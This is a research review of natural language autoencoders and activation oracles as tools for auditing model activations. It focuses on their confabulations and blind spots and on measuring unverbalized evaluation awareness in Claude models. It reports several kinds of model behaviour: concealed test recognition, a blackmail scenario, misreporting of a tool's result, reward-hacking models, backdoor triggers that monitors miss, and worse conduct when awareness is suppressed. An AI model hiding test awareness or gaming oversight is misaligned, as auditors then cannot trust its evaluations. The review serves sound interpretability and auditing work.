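In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that start out as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word embedding, along with a request to describe h, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. It runs only up to the layer that h came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and a learned adjustment turns its activation at the last word into ĥ.

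Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstruction score that developers report is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the language model don't work, because the verbalizer was never trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from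 the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. But Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so the verbalizer learned to write what another model would guess about the activation.

Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor keeps learning to reconstruct activations from them. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also did better on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

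The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their FVE increased. Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a penalty helps prevent this. It measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from what they were after the warm start, and training must balance this distance against better reconstruction. The penalty favors text that resembles the summaries, whether or not it is true.

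Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract and check the descriptions' claims about the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually still related to the passage. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for neighboring words.

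Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Despite this difference, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training while FVE rose.

Anthropic's researchers guard against confabulation by looking for recurring themes, but a shifted sense would recur too.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. They also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then traced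 which features contributed to the answer and confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

The tracing didn't test whether "deception" was the right word. The model told the user the correct sum but misreported what the tool had returned, and people might disagree about whether that is deception. The verbalizer may apply the word to any conflict between what a model has read and what it writes. The researchers could have checked this by looking at how the verbalizer describes a model that corrects an obvious typo without comment.

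### Editing a description to change the model

If a description reflects something that the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behavior in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ, and steered the model with it at the line break:

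h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one symbol in the prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random direction, although the researchers hadn't added anything about preferring odd numbers. The effect was fragile, and the underlying behavior didn't appear to replicate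 through Anthropic's public interface.

Both edits are evidence that the descriptions are connected to states that influence the output, but they are weaker evidence about what the words in the descriptions mean. "Reward" might mean a benefit the model expects to receive or merely whatever the prompt seems to favor, and either meaning predicts more odd numbers after the edit.

### Activation oracles and the logit lens

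An activation oracle is also a modified copy of the model under study. As Denamganaï describes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its prompt contains a question and a placeholder. Near the start of the oracle's processing, the activation h is added to the oracle's own state r at the placeholder, after scaling to the same length:

r → r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

The oracle then generates an answer as any language model would. Its training tasks were answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby words.

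An auditor can therefore ask an oracle directly about deception, but the question may suggest the answer, as it did for the Kwak'wala speakers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording moved the scores by up to 10%. They asked one oracle about a reply to a request about electronic locks, and it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian in the middle of an English conversation, no question suggested that answer. But the oracles in this comparison were trained with a simple recipe and a single set of questions, and better training might reduce both problems.

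The logit lens needs no extra training. It treats an activation as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the words that the model would then be most likely to write. Since the words come from the model's own output step, no second model can add details to them. But if the list includes "deceive", an auditor learns only that the activation points towards that word, not who is deceiving whom or what would count as deceiving.

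### The same score with different words

High reconstruction scores might seem to guarantee that a description means what it says. Denamganaï proves that they can't. Suppose a verbalizer has only two descriptions, "honest" and "deceptive", and uses them correctly. Now let it swap the two words, and let the reconstructor swap them back before it rebuilds the activation:

| Activation comes from | Original description | Swapped description | Word after swapping back | Rebuilt activation |
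|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair sale | "honest" | "deceptive" | "honest" | Fair sale |
| A swindle | "deceptive" | "honest" | "deceptive" | Swindle |

The score is exactly the same, but a person who reads the swapped descriptions will believe the opposite of the truth in both cases.

The general proof covers any relabelling σ that replaces each text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement. Write AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor, and ∘ for applying one step after another. The relabelled pair rebuilds activations by

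(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

because σ⁻¹ undoes σ. Any score that depends only on this round trip is therefore unchanged. What a human reader learns does change, because the human doesn't apply σ⁻¹.

Quine's proxy functions also relabel everything at once, but they leave every sentence true. Here, the human sense of "deceptive" is fixed, so calling a fair sale deceptive is false, and anyone who knows about the sale can check this. The reconstruction score doesn't determine the meaning, but other evidence can settle it.

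A relabelling can also be much subtler. Suppose σ swaps "deceived" and "persuaded" only in descriptions that also mention an order. The reconstruction score is still the same, but "deceived" now has the shifted sense used in earlier examples, where it keeps its human meaning except when somebody misleads another person on instructions.

Denamganaï's proof doesn't show how often training produces such pairs, and real NLAs with higher reconstruction scores might still tend to be more readable. The warm start and the readability penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely, because the verbalizer would have to unlearn most of what it learned from the summaries. They probably protect less against the subtler swap, which would change only a few descriptions.

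There is evidence that training doesn't correct a bad start. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's. The standard NLA's figure had itself fallen from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning, so plausibility can fall while reconstruction improves. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used other models and checked claims against the text, found that the rate of false claims stayed steady.

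### Telling a true account from close rivals

Denamganaï then measured how much people could learn from real descriptions, using computer programs in place of human judges. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which each have a publicly released NLA. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model read the transcript and wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight fluent alternatives to each account by changing one or two claims. In one conversation, the true account mentions a "reality-shifting adventure" and an alternative mentions a "time-traveling adventure". Filters removed alternatives that might also be true.

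A judge has to pick out the true account with the help of an NLA description, the activation itself or the transcript. Its raw score, a, is the average share of rivals that it ranks below the true account. Edited sentences can sound slightly odd, so a judge might do well without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation, which gives a floor, f. The reported gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

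gain = (a − f) / (1 − f)

For example, a language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%.

An easier test used true accounts of other conversations in place of the rivals, so that the judge only had to recognise which conversation the description came from. Another version of the harder test reworded the true account, in case judges were responding to its style. These are the results for Qwen, where an asterisk marks gains that can't be distinguished from zero:

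| Judge and evidence | Right conversation | True account against rivals | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, NLA description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA description | 63.6% | 18.1% | 7.3%* |
| Small model that tests whether one text implies another, NLA description | 2.6%* | 7.4%* | 2.6%* |
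| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9%* |

Most judges could match a description to its conversation, but they could hardly distinguish a true account of that conversation from a false one. Only the language model kept its gain when the true account was reworded. The reconstructors lost their small advantage, so they had probably been responding to wording. Gemma's descriptions were more useful, with gains of 26% for the original accounts and 25% for the reworded ones, but they were still far less useful than the transcript.

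The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to a filter that kept only rivals a language model could reject using the transcript. More importantly, the missing details may never have been in the activation. Each activation came from a single position near the end of the conversation, and a probe applied directly to the activation did no better than the judges who read descriptions. The experiment therefore can't show how much the verbalizer left out or got wrong.

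These descriptions were least useful for small differences. That still matters for concept mismatch, because a shifted sense of a word usually differs from the human sense in a single condition, such as whether someone gave an order.

Replacing the NLA didn't solve the problem. Denamganaï could test an activation oracle only for Gemma. The language model judge gained 19% from the oracle's answers at the layer the NLA uses and 8% at the oracle's usual layer. But the oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", which was not among its training questions, and it might do better if asked about the rival accounts directly. With the logit lens, the judge gained 2% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma.

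The oracle and Gemma's NLA also gave largely different descriptions of the same activation. The NLA's descriptions didn't support 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers, and the oracle's answers didn't support 84% of the concepts in the NLA's descriptions. The two don't necessarily contradict each other, since in the examples Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the conversation's content and the NLA described the format and plan of the reply.

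### Information that does not reach the text

The rival accounts concern facts that anyone can check in the transcript, but auditors need these tools mainly for facts that they can't check there. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused a model's answer. In one example, Qwen answered B to a multiple-choice question without a hint, but switched to D when the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D, so the hint had caused the answer. When the prompt said the professor favored B instead, Qwen still answered B, so the hint had made no difference. Both transcripts with hints show an answer that matches the hint, so an auditor has to compare them with the run without a hint to tell which answer the hint caused.

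A judge who knew the subject could cheat by guessing that the hint was the cause whenever it pointed to a wrong answer. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on sets of questions where this strategy fails. No judge using NLA descriptions gained more than 8% on any set, for either model. The activation oracle did no better. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint.

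Yet the activations contained information that distinguished the two kinds of case. A linear probe trained to tell them apart scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores for Qwen may be slightly too high, because Denamganaï chose the position where the probe worked best. The descriptions also came from only that position, just before the answer. Descriptions of activations at the end of the hint echoed its content whether or not the hint changed the answer.

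So an NLA can leave out information that influences the model's answer and that a simple probe can detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot put some information into words. They mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

Some other intermediate results do appear in the descriptions. Denamganaï describes WorkspaceBench, a set of tests by Camila Blank and colleagues, in which a model completes sentences such as one asking for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The model writes "Fe", and the test checks whether a tool describing its activations mentions "iron", which is in neither the question nor the answer. NLAs found much of this hidden content, but nearly every description also contained a claim that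 the context contradicted. However, a verbalizer with only a rough idea of the text could work out "iron" from the question, as a person could.

This makes the absence of a concept from the descriptions hard for an auditor to interpret. If no description mentions deception, the model may not represent deception, or the verbalizer may have left it out, as it did with the hints.

### Checking single claims

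A reconstruction score applies to a whole description. To find out which claims contribute to it, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop in the score. If z is the description, z′ is the version with claim c changed, and s is a reconstruction score that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, then

Δ(c) = s(z) − s(z′)

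A claim counts as grounded if Δ is above a chosen threshold. Qwen's released NLA had a high overall score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score stayed high when the descriptions were paraphrased but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. It therefore depends on the general subject of a description and hardly at all on any one detail.

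The true share of grounded claims is probably higher. In a control where the activation did encode a topic, a related method detected that topic only 28% of the time. Dingeto also concludes that many of the missing details were absent from the activation. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

An auditor could apply this check by changing "deceived" to "persuaded" in a description. If the reconstruction score doesn't change, it gives no reason to trust the word "deceived". If the score drops, the word carries information that the reconstructor uses, but that information may not match the human concept of deception.

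Dingeto found extreme examples of this in small models trained on template stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a detail from a part of the story that the model had not reached yet. The verbalizer had no access to that detail, so the reconstructor must have been using it as a signal for something else.

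Dingeto's proposed remedy is to train the model under study with an added reward for keeping chosen facts easy for simple linear predictors to read from its activations. In the template stories, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, they stated only 44% to 46% of the facts correctly, compared with almost none without the remedy.

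A probe for the chosen facts was more reliable than the text descriptions. When Dingeto edited descriptions to make them false while keeping their reconstruction score high, the probe still separated false statements from true ones with a score of 0.95. But someone has to supply the correct answers, so the meaning of a word like "deceive" in the probe's results still depends on the examples.

### A second reconstructor

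Private codes should stop working when a different reconstructor uses the descriptions. In Dingeto's stories, a reconstructor with no previous exposure to the pair's output hardly responded to the false wording. The share of false claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not just because the new reconstructor was worse at using descriptions.

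Denamganaï ran a similar test on the released NLAs by also testing each model's reconstructor on the other model's descriptions. With Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at telling true accounts from rivals. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests some private conventions. But when the true accounts were reworded, Gemma's reconstructor did worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï can't explain the reversal. Since neither reconstructor could distinguish the accounts well, private conventions aren't the main reason for the failure.

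Denamganaï also had an outside language model paraphrase descriptions, then measured how far each paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation. On the scale used, 1 is the distance to a description of a different activation. The typical paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation by 0.021, while shuffling the words moved it by 0.152. About 5% of paraphrases moved it by more than 0.25, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

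Swapping reconstructors between the two NLAs detects conventions that only one of them uses, but it doesn't detect words whose meanings have shifted in the same way in both. Both NLAs presumably learned to write from the same kind of summaries by Claude, so they could easily share such shifts.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction fails as a test even without private codes or swapped words. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the explanation leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the explanation with a false one, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes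 the score only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt activation, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one.

They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before it answers "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment tested a prediction of the explanation that the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, and that prediction could have failed. A reconstruction score doesn't test such a prediction. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would work equally well for a reconstructor that needed only to recover Texas, although only the first shows a reader how Texas enters into the answer.

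Changing words in an explanation can change the model's behavior, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" did, and defenders can point to this. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit moved the reconstruction to a different state, and that only the model's later output showed what this state does. Even with that output, the state might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all of these would respond to the steering in the same way.

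A stronger defense is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means, rather than treating the score as proof. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They also gave automated auditors a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. With an NLA, the auditors could identify this hidden aim without access to the training data.

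Šekrst and Geld accept such confirmations, but argue that they are unavailable where auditors most need them. The researchers knew about the hidden aim because somebody had put it in the model. Nobody can look up whether an ordinary model is strategically deceiving its users or believes that somebody is testing it.

Their objection is a strong one against using a reconstruction score as evidence of a model's purposes, and a weaker one against using NLAs to decide what to investigate. They recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, marking explanations as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them, and publishing the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model. An auditor who did this would still have to check both parts for words used in shifted senses. For example, "Active when a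 seller deceives a buyer" only identifies a state, but it will mislead if "deceives" leaves out sellers who act on orders.

### Hidden words and blind spots

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against a more basic doubt about NLAs, that the verbalizer might simply guess at the text around an activation and elaborate on it. The researchers made twelve copies of open models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, and described their activations with the NLAs of the original models. On identical text that contained none of the words, the descriptions named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

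This shows that a verbalizer can produce the right word for a hidden concept, at least for some familiar nouns. But the word doesn't show exactly what the concept covers, since "moon" would be the natural word whether or not the model's concept included the moons of Jupiter.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested oracles on models with secret words. Oracles trained on activations from a model with a particular secret were worse at finding that secret than other oracles, although the researchers had expected them to be especially good at it. For models trained only on the secret-word task and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Counting close associates of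 the word as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret, and every oracle was less accurate on these models.

Probes could still detect the word inside oracles that failed to say it. The researchers traced the failure to the later stages of processing, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. If a concept is present in all the activations an oracle is trained on, the oracle may learn to treat it as background.

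The finding matters most to auditors who train an oracle specifically for the model they are investigating. If that model is constantly preparing to deceive people, the oracle might learn to leave deception out of its answers. Auditors can guard against this by also using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, and by planting the concept in some activations to check that each oracle detects it. Until an oracle passes this check, its failure to detect the concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

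## A case from model audits, the label "evaluation awareness"

Before releasing a model, developers run tests, called evaluations, to learn how it will behave in ordinary use. The results are less informative if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could also recognise one without mentioning it, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unverbalized evaluation awareness. In work that included the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they looked for it in text descriptions of the model's activations generated by a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

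In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The developers want to know whether it will blackmail him. Opus 4.6 chose not to in one transcript, and there was no mention of a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". There is no mention of a test there either, and a person might think the same about a scam email. Other descriptions from this evaluation are more explicit about testing, such as "this is a safety evaluation context". Even in those, "evaluation" may stand for something that usually accompanies a test.

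### How the researchers measured it

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. An automated grader then decided whether each description referred to a benchmark or a test. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did.

Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This suggests that the grader applies their rule reliably, but the rule depends on a decision about what counts as awareness. It counts "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", where MMLU is a well-known set of exam questions for AI models, but not "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress". A person can notice that a question resembles a well-known exam without believing that they are being tested.

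The researchers applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. For comparison, they also applied it to transcripts from ordinary use, including 50 from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It flagged 2 of those 50 (4%), which they took as a rough noise level. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected it was being evaluated. The model voiced that suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

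With only 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. It also depends heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If each description has a chance p of being flagged by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.1%, but about 40% when p is 1%. A grader that made slightly more mistakes on exam questions than on coding could therefore produce a large difference between transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model estimates a 20% chance that it is being tested.

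On the blackmail evaluation, the measure found awareness less often than the model voiced it. The measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response that runs to thousands, but even tokens right next to the voiced suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. For the Opus 4.6 system card, its published report on the model, Anthropic had used an activation oracle on the same evaluation, also with 50 tokens per transcript, and the oracle's answers indicated very high rates of unspoken awareness. The question put to the oracle may have suggested the answer, or the NLA may have left the suspicion out.

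Other testing also suggests that the model recognises evaluations more often than it mentions them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy think tank, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model labels ordinary use as a test, since a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

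### Three manipulations

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measure changed too.

The comparison between evaluations and ordinary use was one such check. Besides coding transcripts, it included randomly chosen user conversations and conversations flagged for harmful content or for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The measure was low on all of these, which supports the claim that the descriptions distinguish many evaluations from ordinary use, even when users are hostile.

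In the second manipulation, the researchers steered the model at every layer, using the difference between its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it. The prompts stayed the same, so the descriptions must depend on more than a prompt's appearance. But the activations that the NLA described contained the direction the researchers had added. The NLA may just have detected a direction made with the word "testing" and written "testing", much as a model can name an injected concept without using the word in its human sense.

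The direction also depends on the exact prompts. In the contrast that had the largest effects in the system card, one prompt describes "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other describes "an AI having a conversation with a user". The prompts differ both in whether there is a test and in whether the conversation is simulated.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the prompt's wording affects the probe direction in ten small open models. Pairing six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions made with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. With different wordings, the cosine was 0.37. If large models behave similarly, two teams that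 both steer "towards evaluation awareness" may be changing rather different things.

In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One original prompt, from a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, asked which of four lettered compounds matched some laboratory data. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and had no lettered options. On all eleven evaluations, the measure stayed the same or fell, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewritten prompts were still tests, so the measure seems to respond to how much a prompt looks like a test. That fits a belief about being tested, but the rewriting changed the layout, tone and apparent purpose of the question all at once.

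### Other states that would respond alike

Šekrst and Geld accept that these manipulations reveal some state that differs between evaluations and ordinary use. They object that none of them checks whether this state is the model's belief that somebody is testing it. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. (This is a case of their general argument that identifying a state doesn't explain it.)

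Experiments on open models show that the objection is realistic. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from casual user requests. She then had another model rewrite user requests in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as "evaluation" and none of the casually worded test prompts, so it had learned the format.

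When she trained a second probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, the error on rewritten user requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified all of the casual test prompts. Those prompts were all opening lines from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have been detecting that collection. Neither probe flagged any prompt from two sets of harmful requests used to test model safety, so the "evaluation" category they detected didn't include safety tests.

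Models that classify the prompts themselves can make the same mistake. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that Gemma 2 9B could tell evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.676. On Devbunova's prompts, its score fell to 0.508, which is close to chance. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, examined the reasons six open models gave for calling a prompt an evaluation. In the smallest models, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or details that looked invented. In the largest two, about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. These explanations may be confabulated, but they suggest that "evaluation" could mean different things in models of different sizes.

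The exact meaning of the label affects what an auditor should conclude. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the state labelled "evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.6 during simulated audit conversations, the model cooperated more often with harmful instructions and with users who wanted something harmful. If the steering suppressed a belief that it was being tested, that belief would also be missing in real use, and the model might behave worse there than the evaluations suggest. If the suppressed state is instead part of how the model recognises misuse, it would also be active when a real criminal asked for help, and the evaluations would be a fair guide. Anthropic raises both possibilities.

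Behavior alone may not settle the question. Nayan and colleagues told 35 open models either that a grader would assess their response or that the situation was real. On average, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% with the first statement and to 12.2% with the second.

### Cases on which the candidates disagree

The evidence so far suggests at least five meanings for "evaluation" in the descriptions. Each case in this table fits one of them and none of the others:

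| Candidate meaning | Case that fits only this meaning | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is testing the model | The model recognises a real bug report from a benchmark, though the prompt looks like ordinary work | No result that isolates this case |
| The prompt has a benchmark's format | A user lists four real job offers as options A to D | Similar prompts, but only for other models |
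| The situation is made up | A novelist asks for help with a scene | No separate result |
| Somebody is trying to manipulate the model | A real user flatters the model to get help with a fraud | Low rates on flagged user conversations |
| The text is about evaluations | An engineer asks for help designing one | Both of the flagged coding transcripts |

Any two candidates therefore disagree on two of the five cases. For example, an auditor could use either the job offers or the fraud to decide between benchmark format and manipulation.

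The published data count most clearly against interpreting the label as manipulation. If "evaluation" meant that someone was trying to manipulate the model, real jailbreak attempts should have produced many flags. The comparison is imperfect because the flagged conversations also included harmful requests without any manipulation.

Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. Either the NLA sometimes mentions testing because testing is the topic, or the grader mistook a description of the topic for awareness. The topic can't explain the flags on GPQA, though, because chemistry questions don't discuss evaluations.

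Neither of the other two rivals explains all the results on its own. A state that tracks benchmark formats wouldn't explain the blackmail result, because the story doesn't look like a benchmark question. A state that tracks made-up situations wouldn't explain why some descriptions of SWE-bench mention the benchmark by name, because its programming tasks are based on real problems in software projects. But the model could have both states, and together they could explain both results. The grader's verdicts wouldn't show the difference between them, because it gives "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" and "this is a safety evaluation context" the same verdict.

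Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Šekrst and Geld illustrate it with a state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, which might represent Texas or just those three cities. Testing the state on another Texan city would help show which, and testing on new kinds of evaluation would help in the same way with "evaluation awareness".

There is some evidence that Opus 4.6 treats tests and fiction differently. The system card also describes steering with a direction that contrasts "a fictional scenario" with "a real scenario". Suppressing that direction had much less effect on the model's behavior and its voiced suspicions than suppressing the one for testing. This doesn't establish whether the NLA's descriptions track testing or fiction. In an earlier model, a state with a different label had a similar role. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s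 being tested* reports that suppressing features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" made that model voice fewer suspicions of a test.

Later audits have kept the label, but their results suggest that it covers several things. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports flagging only 7 of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions. The flagged descriptions from simulated audits include "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes", "red-teaming/jailbreak transcript" and "sophisticated manipulation test". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but a jailbreak transcript could come from a real attacker. A probe built from prompts with and without an explicit mention of testing agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The probe was noisy, so the weak agreement may not reflect a difference in meaning. The system card for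 the later Claude Mythos 5 lists evaluation awareness separately from reasoning about being graded. In it, Anthropic says it has introduced more detailed measurements of the nature of this awareness.

### A description that led to something checkable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in another language, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They could check the descriptions against the language the model went on to use, and the descriptions hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt, appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

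The descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This clue led to the faulty training examples, which paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anyone with access to the data can see the fault in these examples. Retraining the model without them would test whether they caused the switching.

Even this success doesn't show exactly what "Russian" meant in the descriptions. The state might have represented a Russian-speaking user, a prompt translated from Russian, or a plan to answer in Russian. The faulty examples fit all three, and any of them would have been a good reason to search the data. So a word can help find a fault even if its meaning is slightly off. For evaluation awareness, the researchers have nothing like the training examples to check, and the choice between similar meanings changes the conclusion about safety.

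A case report like this one can show that a description contained information that the model had not written down and that helped researchers find a real fault. It doesn't show how often descriptions are right, because researchers are less likely to publish unsuccessful leads. Success with "Russian" also doesn't show that the same NLA uses "evaluation" in its human sense.

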